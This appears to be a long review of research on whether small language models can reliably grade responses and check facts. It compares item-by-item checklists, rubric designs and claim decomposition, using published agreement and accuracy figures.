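Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, barely beat guessing when it used its own analysis. With GPT-4o's analysis, its agreement with GPT-4o almost doubled, to 70.3%. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the analysis reveals GPT-4o's assessment of the response. Agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer test, and it rose from 36.4% to 58.2%. GPT-4o itself agreed with Claude on 60.7% of comparisons, only 2.5 percentage points more than the small model did.

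The two largest graders agreed with Claude almost as often without GPT-4o's analysis as with it. Small models therefore seem to have much more trouble working out what is good or bad about a response than turning an analysis into a score. But Qwen2-1.5B may have only translated GPT-4o's assessment into a number, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can check anything for itself.

To study the checking itself, the researchers broke the analysis into yes-or-no questions, using the checklist that WildBench provides for each request. They asked each question several times, and over three attempts Qwen2-1.5B contradicted itself on more than half of them. They also asked the questions in a single conversation, with the earlier answers all filled in as "yes" or all as "no". This changed the grader's answer more often for questions later in the list, and it tended to affect smaller models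 more. A small grader that writes a long analysis may therefore make an early mistake that affects the rest of it.

### RocketEval's three steps

RocketEval tries to avoid both problems. First, a strong model (GPT-4o) reads the request and writes five to ten yes-or-no questions about what a response should contain. The questions should be relevant, distinguish good responses from bad ones, and not depend on one another. GPT-4o writes one list per request, and the same list is used for every response to that request.

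One request in WildBench is to find the stresses in a thin-walled cylinder 300 mm across, with walls 2 mm thick and an internal pressure of 5 megapascals. One item on GPT-4o's checklist is whether the response calculates the tangential stress as pressure × radius / thickness and gets 375 megapascals (5 × 150 / 2). A grader who knows no engineering can look for that formula and that number, so the item works like a small reference answer. In Lin's experiment with examination questions, too, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the graders' consistency. But nobody checks GPT-4o's work, so if it had written 750, every grader using the list would reward the wrong value.

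In the second step, the small model answers each question in a separate call, so it can't see its other answers. RocketEval also records how confident the model is:

item score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each word as its reply. If it gives 60% to "yes", 20% to "no" and the rest to other words, the item scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When the two probabilities are close, the item scores about 0.5, whereas a forced yes or no would turn a small difference between them into a score of 1 or 0.

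The third step combines the item scores. The simplest rule is to average them. If trusted scores exist for some responses, a statistical model can also learn which items matter most. For the cylinder, it gave the item on radial stress a weight of 0.296 and the item on finding the inner radius only 0.069. RocketEval then mixes the two results:

final score = (1 − α) × average + α × learned prediction

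The value of α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the request. It is high when the trusted scores are spread evenly over the scale and low when they are bunched together. If every system did about equally well on a request, the scores give little information about which items matter.

### Good rankings, weaker verdicts

With these checklists, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B ranked systems on WildBench in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena users did. The Spearman correlation was 0.965, compared with 0.818 when the model wrote its own analysis and 0.979 for GPT-4o. Grading 1,000 systems would cost about $28 with Gemma-2-2B, including $2.87 for the checklists, and $3,400 with GPT-4o.

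The ranking covered only 12 systems, which make 66 pairs. The Kendall's tau values that Wei and colleagues report imply that Gemma-2-2B put 62 of those pairs in the same order as the users did, and GPT-4o 63. Gemma-2-2B's own analyses had matched the users on 54. That improvement is substantial, but a difference of one pair can't show that Gemma-2-2B ranks systems as well as GPT-4o. Other small graders did worse. With simple averaging, Llama-3.2-1B's ranking had a correlation of −0.357 with the users' ranking, which means it was closer to the reverse of their order. Learned weights raised the correlation to 0.846.

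Judging individual responses is harder because errors can't cancel out. The researchers tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations for which people had compared responses by six systems. They also tried a fixed checklist that asked about every response's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human verdicts.

| Grader | Own analysis | Fixed checklist | Checklist written for the request |
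|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

People agreed with one another on 64.7% of these comparisons and with GPT-4o on 66.6%. Llama-3-8B came close to these rates with a checklist written for the request. Gemma-2-2B still fell well short, although it scored 0.965 in the ranking test. Llama-3.2-1B stayed at the level of guessing. Size alone can't explain that, because Qwen2.5-0.5B, about half as large, rose from 24.9% with its own analysis to 54.3% with the checklist.

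Splitting the task into a fixed checklist isn't enough. The fixed checklist raised agreement for the smallest graders, which had been close to guessing, but lowered it for the three larger ones in the table. A grader still needs to know the right answer to judge whether a response is accurate, and the questions written for each request contain much of that knowledge. All the graders in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Current small models start from a higher level, so their gains may be smaller.

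### Expert lists and derived criteria

RocketEval suggests that weak graders should work item by item, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* seems to conflict with this. In that paper, Dev and colleagues at the US research organization RAND recommend a single undivided rubric as the default, and suggest trying one item at a time only for smaller models or long lists.

The most relevant test used BioTAQ, a set of 48 questions about laboratory techniques in biology, each with one response by a small language model. Experts had listed 1 to 22 required elements for each question, and three biologists with doctorates had scored the responses. Dev and colleagues had five models grade the same responses in two ways. In one, the model received the whole list and gave a total score. In the other, it marked each element as present or absent in a separate call, and a program added up the marks. The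 errors below are average distances from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale. The last two columns give their 95% confidence intervals.

| Grader | Error, whole list at once | Error, one item at a time | Interval, whole list at once | Interval, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.207–0.323 | 0.109–0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.125–0.238 | 0.100–0.209 |
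| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.102–0.205 | 0.096–0.175 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.086–0.191 | 0.099–0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.086–0.163 | 0.096–0.201 |

Grading one item at a time reduced the error of all three small models and slightly increased that of both large ones. The range across models narrowed from 0.120–0.263 to 0.136–0.155, so it hardly mattered which model did the grading. Simplifying a grading task is meant to have this effect, but here part of the narrowing came from the large models getting worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many requirements at once, while large models do it well.

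These results are uncertain because they come from only 48 responses. The two intervals overlap for every model, though barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. There could still be a real difference. Each model graded the same responses both ways, so comparing its paired errors directly would be a more sensitive test. Models with equal average errors may also have given different verdicts, since they could have made their mistakes on different responses.

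Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked the same items, and their average error was 0.187. All five models had lower error than the assistants when they worked item by item. Three people is a small sample, but the result suggests that the remaining error isn't specific to models. Some items may be hard to apply without expertise, even with a description of what to look for.

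A second test gave the opposite result. TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software, and biologists scored 70 of these attempts from 0 to 6. Grading one item at a time raised the error of all five models, including the small ones. For GPT-4.1 it rose from 0.038 to 0.086, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.060 to 0.081. This is possibly because the stages of an order depend on one another, so a grader that considers them separately may lose useful context. The errors were also low to begin with, so grading items separately could not have reduced them much.

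The clearest failures came from a different kind of splitting, in which a model (o4-mini) broke a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale. An optimization program then chose the weights using 85 invented examples. On HarmBench, where graders score how far a response complies with a harmful request, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 with the original rubric to 0.235 with the derived criteria. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.133 to 0.387. All five models did worse, and none of the intervals overlapped. On student essays, the derived criteria also raised every model's error, though only from 0.134 to 0.136 for GPT-4.1.

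The derived criteria for essays show why this kind of splitting may not help. On the six-level subcriterion "Structure and Coherence", a level 5 essay is "well organized" and a level 6 essay is "exceptionally well organized". The grader still has to make the same kind of fine judgment, but now four times. The optimization program also gave structure almost half the total weight (0.488) and the use of evidence only 0.148, an odd balance for persuasive writing.

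Unlike the general rubric, the BioTAQ lists specify what a correct response to a particular question contains. RocketEval's successful checklists also came from a model, so the difference isn't simply that experts write good lists and models write bad ones. The results fit better if we consider who wrote the criteria separately from what the criteria were written for.

| Author | Criteria for one request | General criteria for every response |
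|---|---|---|
| People | BioTAQ: lower errors for small graders when they worked item by item | RocketEval's fixed checklist: mixed results, worse for several graders |
| A model | RocketEval: higher agreement with people for nearly all small graders | HarmBench: higher errors for all five graders |

Writing a checklist for the particular request seems to matter more than who writes it. The evidence is indirect because these experiments used different tasks and graders, and none gave the same graders an expert's list and a model's list for the same requests. The HarmBench criteria also used scales with several levels, while the others used yes-or-no items, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the scales.

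### Separate calls and examples

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested separately some of the changes that other studies made together. They used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as graders, neither of which is small. Part of the study used InfoBench, in which experts gave each response an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed the instructions. The table gives Kendall's tau between each grader and the experts.

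| Grader | One overall score | All questions in one call | One question per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.470 | 0.166 | 0.445 |

Both graders answered "yes" far too often when all the questions were in one call. Giving each question its own call brought their answers much closer to the experts'. This fits RocketEval's finding that earlier answers influence later ones. Separate calls also usually did better on student essays, though GPT-4o was sometimes more accurate with all the criteria together. GPT-4o had no such trouble with the BioTAQ lists, so the effect must depend on the task or the prompt.

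Even with separate calls, the checklist didn't beat the overall score. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because each compares the grader with human grades of the same kind. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a checklist is always better than one overall judgment, at least for a capable grader. Huynh and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may be the final step, because the share of "yes" answers gives a trivial instruction the same weight as a crucial one.

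They also tried adding background information and examples of high-, medium- and low-scoring work. On one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.547 to 0.507. The additions made little difference on InfoBench's yes-or-no questions, probably because the InfoBench examples came from other tasks with other questions, while the example essays answered the same assignment as the essay being graded. An example seems to help most when it shows how to apply the same checklist item the grader is using.

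### Finding the evidence before scoring

A rubric for school science might give three points for a valid conclusion plus two suggested improvements to the experiment, two points if one of those parts is missing, and so on. A grader has to find these parts in the answer and then work out the points. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues split these steps into two model calls. In the first, a model fills in a form that records whether there is a valid conclusion, which improvements the student suggests and how many there are. In the second, a model reads the form, the answer and the rubric, then assigns the score. The researchers designed a form by hand for each assignment.

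They compared this with asking for a score directly, on about 6,700 student answers and essays. The table shows agreement with human scores before and after adding the form, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Student work | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.701 → 0.717 |
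| Biology answers | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.681 → 0.743 |
| English answers | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.540 → 0.629 |
| Essays | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.251 → 0.344 |

The 8-billion-parameter model started close to zero, so modest improvements look large in the relative gains that Wang and colleagues emphasize, such as 74% in science compared with 2% for GPT-4o. The gap between the two models narrowed clearly only in science, from 0.551 to 0.456. It hardly changed in English, and it grew in biology and on essays. Even with the form, the small model was still far less reliable than GPT-4o without one. The method improves many graders, but it doesn't make this weak grader agree with a strong one.

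Biology was the exception for both Llama models. Its rubric only requires the grader to count key elements, so the form adds little, and a mistake in filling it in can carry over to the score. The researchers checked some of the forms against human annotations. In science, the forms correctly recorded whether the conclusion was valid 89.9% of the time, but the exact number of improvements to the experiment's design only 71.7% of the time. Finding evidence is therefore also a source of error.

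Under the science rubric, the completed form almost determines the score. Once the grader knows whether there is a valid conclusion and how many improvements the student suggested, it only has to add up the points. AutoSCORE leaves this addition to the model, but a program could do it without error, as one did for the BioTAQ lists. That would be an easy way to give a weak grader less to do.

### Why a yes-or-no format isn't enough

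Strong graders can agree very well on carefully written items. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks, such as explaining how a program behaves or reorganizing its code. Professional software engineers wrote a list of yes-or-no items for each task, averaging 10 to 17 items depending on the type of work. Each item had to make sense on its own. Three experts reviewed every list, and the researchers removed items that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

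Three frontier models graded the same responses on 1,306 items, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. On 200 items that people had also graded, three models had kappas of 0.78 to 0.88 with the human verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five gradings on 99.2% of items. Raghavendra and colleagues credit the design of the items for this agreement, but they didn't test vaguer items for comparison or try any weak graders. The figures show that strong models can agree closely when the items are good, but not whether a weak model would do as well on the same lists.

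Results are less encouraging for medical conversations. HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) is a benchmark with yes-or-no criteria written by physicians and a set of physicians' verdicts for testing graders. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used these verdicts to test five current models of different sizes, from Claude Opus 5.5 down to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The five models agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.375). Their majority verdict scored 0.681 against the physicians' majority on macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and fails and has a maximum of 1.

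Model size explains little of the disagreement. The three small models had an average kappa of 0.378 with one another, and the three Claude models, two of them larger, had 0.410. The two groups also differ in how many companies' models they contain, so this small gap may have nothing to do with size. Part of the problem is that physicians often disagree about these verdicts. The criteria may also contribute. This test applies 34 criteria to 1,000 items from many different conversations, so they can't specify what a good reply to a particular patient would contain, whereas the items in *SWE Atlas* can specify what a good answer about a particular program would contain.

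One of the 34 criteria caused a simpler error. It requires that a response not ask the user for more information. As a check before the main experiment, Han and Kim invented a user who says that a clinic's directory lists "Desk Azure" for collecting a document, then asks where to collect it. The bad response asks which desk the directory names. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this response asks a needless question and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met, adding that this meant the response failed the requirement. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the bad response but gave no explanation.

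The graders in *SWE Atlas* don't have to make that reversal. For an undesirable behavior, such as adding a risky kind of code, they report only whether the behavior is present, and a program turns "yes" into a failure. The instructions also settle other points on which graders could disagree. If an item contains several requirements, the response must meet all of them. If an item introduces examples with a phrase like "such as", the response needs only one. Graders must not consider whether the behavior in the item is desirable, since the experts have already decided that.

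Rewriting an unclear item can make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric for news summaries on which graders disagreed most. Agreement among the graders (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. The model could make the wording clearer, but it had no information about which meaning the experts had intended. That information would have to come from the person who wrote the item or from a few examples of the experts' verdicts.

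### What makes an item easy to apply

These studies suggest several ways to write items that a weak grader can apply reliably. The earlier question about Earth's seasons can illustrate them.

| Harder to apply | Easier to apply | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the cause correctly | States that the tilt of Earth's axis causes the seasons | The item supplies the knowledge |
| Covers the two hemispheres well | States that the hemispheres have opposite seasons | The grader looks for content and doesn't judge quality |
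| Mentions more direct sunlight and longer days | Two items, one for sunlight and one for day length | Each item has one requirement |
| Doesn't blame distance from the Sun | Blames distance from the Sun for summer heat ("yes" loses a point) | A program does the reversal |
| Gives another effect of this | States that the tilt changes the length of the day | The item makes sense on its own |

Supplying the knowledge has the best support. It is the main difference between RocketEval's successful checklists and its fixed one, and it helps a small grader in the same way a reference answer does. Asking about each item in a separate call also has good support, although TwistDNA shows that some tasks need more context. The evidence for the other changes is weaker. The advice to avoid negatives comes from one criterion that two models misread, and the advice to ask one thing at a time comes mostly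 from strong graders, which agreed on items that followed it. No study here varied these properties one at a time with a weak grader.

A checklist should also say how to grade borderline cases. The chatbot's reply only implied the point about opposite seasons, so an author who wants graders to agree on that item can add that an implication counts, or that it doesn't, and give an example of each. People should also be able to agree on what an item requires. On InfoBench, the models' overall scores matched the human ones much better when all three experts had given the same score. If experts can't agree on an item, there is no clear standard for judging a weak grader's verdict on it.

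Making a checklist item easier to apply can change what it measures. "States that the hemispheres have opposite seasons" is easier to apply than "covers the two hemispheres well", but a response can contain the statement and still explain it badly. A very specific item can also reject a good response that takes an approach the item's author didn't foresee. When the task is to calculate the stress in a cylinder, the author can foresee nearly everything that matters. For an essay, the features that are easy to check are often not the ones that make it good. Any grader can tell whether an essay opens with a question, for example, but that has little to do with how good the essay is.

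## When does checking one claim at a time help a weak fact-checker?

Checking one claim at a time seems to help a weak fact-checker most when a text contains many facts and each claim gets its own evidence. For a single sentence whose evidence is already provided, splitting it into claims has made little difference on average and has made some good checkers worse. The result also depends on how well another model splits the text.

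### One sentence through the pipeline

A fact-checking pipeline takes the claims it checks from the response itself, so nobody has to predict what the response will say, as they would when writing a checklist. The knowledge comes from evidence, such as web pages. The checker (the grader in this pipeline) only has to decide whether that evidence supports each claim.

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Albert Einstein published the theory of special relativity in 1905, won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for it, and was the most likeable scientist of the century." *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a shorter version of this example to show how splitting a sentence into separate claims works.

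A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, because the checker won't see the others. The pipeline then drops any claims that evidence can't settle. It searches for evidence on each remaining claim, and the checker labels the claim as supported or not.

| Extracted claim | Rewritten claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein published the theory of special relativity in 1905 | No change needed | The paper appeared in 1905 | Supported |
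| He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics | Albert Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics | The list of winners includes Einstein | Supported |
| He won it for this theory | Albert Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of special relativity | The prize citation names the photoelectric effect | Not supported |
| He was the most likeable scientist of the century | Dropped as an opinion | None | None |

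The last step combines the labels, usually in one of two ways. The pipeline can report the share of checked claims that are supported, which is 2/3 here, or accept the text only if every checked claim is supported, in which case this text fails. The share gives partial credit, which is useful for comparing systems. The strict rule is suited to deciding whether to accept a text, but a single wrong label can change the verdict.

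The rewriting step matters because people rarely write sentences that stand alone. A search for "He won it for this theory", for example, would find nothing useful. Tran and colleagues looked at 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had split in two and found that the second part began with a pronoun 46.2% of the time.

Checking one claim at a time comes from FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). FActScore split model-written biographies into single facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a model to search the web for evidence on each fact. VeriScore, a later variant, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

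These methods require many checks. A FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024, *MiniCheck*).

### When the evidence is already at hand

Tang and colleagues give an example of an error that splitting a summary into separate claims might expose. A summary of a broadcast says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the broadcast, the expert blames the airlines for labor problems but agrees that they can't control the weather. The summary looks right at a glance, but a checker that judges "experts disagree about the weather" separately is more likely to notice the mistake.

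To test this, the researchers used ten datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a sentence. They split each sentence into facts, typically two to four, and had the checker compare each fact with the same document. A sentence passed only if all its facts did. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

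| Checker | Whole sentence | Split into facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7% | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6% | 72.7% | +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

Every checker except GPT-4 is a small specialized system with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Splitting hurt the weakest one the most, so weak checkers don't always benefit from it. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four. With GPT-4, the cost of the whole test rose from $107 to $212.

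Here, training the checker worked better than splitting sentences into separate claims. Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck-FT5 on artificial examples that require checking several facts in a sentence at once. On whole sentences, it came within 0.6 percentage points of GPT-4 and cost 24 cents to run. A small checker that has learned to keep track of several facts has less need for sentences to be split.

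Rewriting sentences to stand alone didn't help either. It left GPT-4's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered that of most small checkers. But the checkers already had the right document in this test, so neither splitting nor rewriting could improve the search for evidence. Tang and colleagues note that both may be necessary when a system must find its own evidence.

### Weaker checkers and longer texts

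*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) included the search for evidence, which was done separately for each claim, in Wikipedia or through Google. The paper compared three ways of splitting texts into claims and three checkers on four collections of texts, which ranged from single Wikipedia statements to Bing Chat responses about ten times as long. The checker gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The pipeline combined the scores with a harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down strongly, and accepted the text if the result was above 0.5.

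The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the collections. The MiniCheck model here is a larger version with 7 billion parameters.

| Texts | Checker | Not split | Split by VeriScore | Split by WiCE's method | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia statements | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia statements | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
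| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting the Wikipedia statements into single claims helped the weak checker, AlignScore, a little and hurt the strong one, MiniCheck, considerably. FActScore's splitting method narrowed the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 14, but mostly by making MiniCheck worse, and AlignScore remained close to guessing.

MiniCheck was the weaker of the two checkers on the longer ChatGPT responses. Two of the three methods raised its balanced accuracy slightly, while its F1 score rose from 48% to about 68%. This suggests that MiniCheck began giving one verdict more often, rather than becoming much better at telling true claims from false ones.

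Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

gain = A(simple) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A(simple) is the checker's accuracy on simple claims, and A(whole) is its accuracy on the unsplit text. The term e is the chance that a search for the whole text misleads the checker. E is the chance that something goes wrong when the pipeline splits the text and runs several searches, so it is usually larger than e.

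Suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of simple claims gains 0.80 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.11. A strong checker that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about 0.04, because its improvement on the easier task is too small to offset the extra errors. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E and e separately, so we can use the formula to explain the pattern but not to predict whether a particular pipeline will benefit.

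Splitting a text into claims helps more when the text is long, because a long text leaves more room for improvement. Hu and colleagues tested this with 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences, which GPT-4o split into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence passages, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of claims was never larger than the number of sentences. This is the strongest evidence that splitting helps with long texts, although we can't tell from F1 alone how much of the gain came from better judgment.

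In another test, though, splitting recovered almost none of the accuracy MiniCheck lost when the researchers added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia statement. Its balanced accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and the best splitting method raised it only to 56.5%. The original labels may not fit all the longer texts, since some of the added sentences could be unsupported.

### How much should one claim contain?

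FActScore aims for claims with a single fact. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested whether that is the best size. They measure a claim's size as:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

The researchers merged single facts into larger claims and recorded how confident several small checkers were at each size. They measured size as atomicity, which is 0 for a claim with one fact, 1 for two facts, and 2 for four. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities a checker gives to "true" and "false".

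The best claim size varied by checker, and the smallest claims were not always the easiest for a weak one. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model about claims with two, and a specially trained 3-billion-parameter model about claims with four. The best claim size for a given model could also change with the prompt.

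Lu and colleagues then trained a small policy, a model that decides whether to split each claim in two or leave it alone. They rewarded the policy when splitting made the checker more confident. Measuring confidence doesn't require correct labels, and in their tests confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

The policy raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on claims from PerplexityAI that contained two or four facts, but not on claims from ChatGPT. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, it produced the highest confidence of the five methods and the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy on these claims with retrieved evidence was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the other methods.

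The policy may simply have made the checker more likely to accept claims. That would help if most of the PerplexityAI claims were true and most of the ChatGPT claims were false. The scores fit this explanation. Several other methods had accuracies of exactly 0.392 on the four-fact PerplexityAI claims and 0.835 on the ChatGPT ones. A checker that rejected everything would get the same scores if those were the shares of false claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, later tried the same method on Bing Chat responses. It accepted 93.7% of the supported responses but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones.

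A claim taken from a medical answer can be too small to judge alone. A laboratory result means little without the normal range, and a treatment may be right only under a stated condition. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people group 5,755 single facts from 276 medical answers into 2,524 larger claims, putting together the facts that belong together. GPT-5.4 also grouped the facts automatically. Six checkers then judged the claims from memory. The table shows their F1 for finding false claims.

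| Checker | Single facts | Grouped by people | Grouped by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

Human grouping improved every checker's score, although the gains for the two Llama models weren't statistically significant. Automatic grouping clearly helped only GPT-5.4, and four of the others did worse than with single facts. Weak checkers seem to depend more on how well the text is divided. But Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.471 to 0.533 with automatic groups on a set of much shorter medical answers. The experiment compares two ways of dividing an answer, so it doesn't show whether either is better than leaving the answer whole.

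### Why the evidence has to be split too

A search for the whole sentence about Einstein will mostly find biographies, which mention relativity and the Nobel Prize but may not give the reason for the prize. A search for the third claim alone is more likely to find the prize citation. If the pipeline attaches the same biographies to every claim, the checker still has to find the relevant line, and must search the same pages three times.

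*QuanTemp* (2024), an earlier benchmark of numerical claims, shows a similar pattern. Splitting claims helped most when they were partly true, and the researchers attribute this to better retrieval of evidence. Checking a partly true claim requires evidence about both the true part and the false part, and a single search can easily miss one of them.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied the effect of evidence more directly. They split 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified their verdict. The model Qwen3-14B then decided whether each original rumor was true or false. It read all of a rumor's sub-claims in one prompt, unlike a pipeline that checks each claim separately.

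| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumor with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

On this dataset, PHEMEPlus, splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a human verdict. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting with the same evidence repeated for each sub-claim lowered F1 by 0.0672, from 0.755 to 0.688. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence matches the sub-claims. But the MMM-Fact test also lacked human verdicts, so evidence alone doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

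In a fairer comparison from the table, where the model had human verdicts in both cases, giving each sub-claim its own evidence raised F1 by 0.040. Without verdicts, it lowered F1 below the score for the unsplit rumor. Matching evidence to sub-claims therefore helped only when the model also had the verdicts. This limits its use for a weak checker, which is supposed to provide those verdicts.

The researchers also replaced the human verdicts with Qwen3-14B's, using a smaller test set. F1 was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Separate evidence seems to have made the model's mistakes about individual sub-claims less harmful. However, people had selected that evidence, and a working pipeline would have to find its own.

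Cheap current models seem to read evidence well when the question is narrow. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks a complicated search question into separate requirements and checks a proposed answer against each one. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of GPT-5-mini's 118 verdicts and 142 of Gemini 3 Flash's 148, though these verdicts covered only ten proposed answers per model. The reviewers judged each verdict against the evidence the system had retrieved, so the result shows that the models rarely misread that evidence, but the search could still have missed something.

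### Can a small model do the splitting?

A pipeline with a cheap checker is still expensive if it needs an expensive model to extract the claims. Iqbal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 cost $23.63 to divide their medical answers into grouped claims. Gemma 4 31B cost $0.29 and matched the human groupings equally well, although GPT-5.4 improved less as a checker when it used Gemma's groups instead of its own. Across all combinations of six splitters and six checkers, the choice of checker affected the average score about six times as much as the choice of splitter.

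In *CREDENCE*, Tran and colleagues tried to improve small splitters by finding and repairing their mistakes. Simple rules flag claims that still contain two statements, omit a name or number from the original, or repeat another claim. A program makes the obvious repairs, and if problems remain, the model gets one more attempt. On 100 sentences in the style of social media posts, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs that passed all the checks rose from 45% to 88%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 99%.

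The researchers acknowledge that this test favored the method, because they had built the sentences with the same rules that the program uses for repairs. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the program's repairs did not measurably change how many of Qwen3-8B's claims still contained two statements. Even so, Qwen3-8B with the full repair process split these sentences about as well as Gemini did without it, so a small model may be good enough for ordinary sentences.

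Magomere and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to split sentences into claims and measured the effect on fact-checking. They prompt the model to find the checkable part of a sentence, rewrite it to stand alone, note any relationships such as cause or time, and only then extract the claims. They first trained it on examples generated by a 405-billion-parameter model, then rewarded it for claims that led the checker to the right verdict and met a checklist of quality requirements. The checker was the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model that Hu and colleagues used.

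| Splitter | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy of the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompt | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, new prompt | 8.2 | 69.8% |
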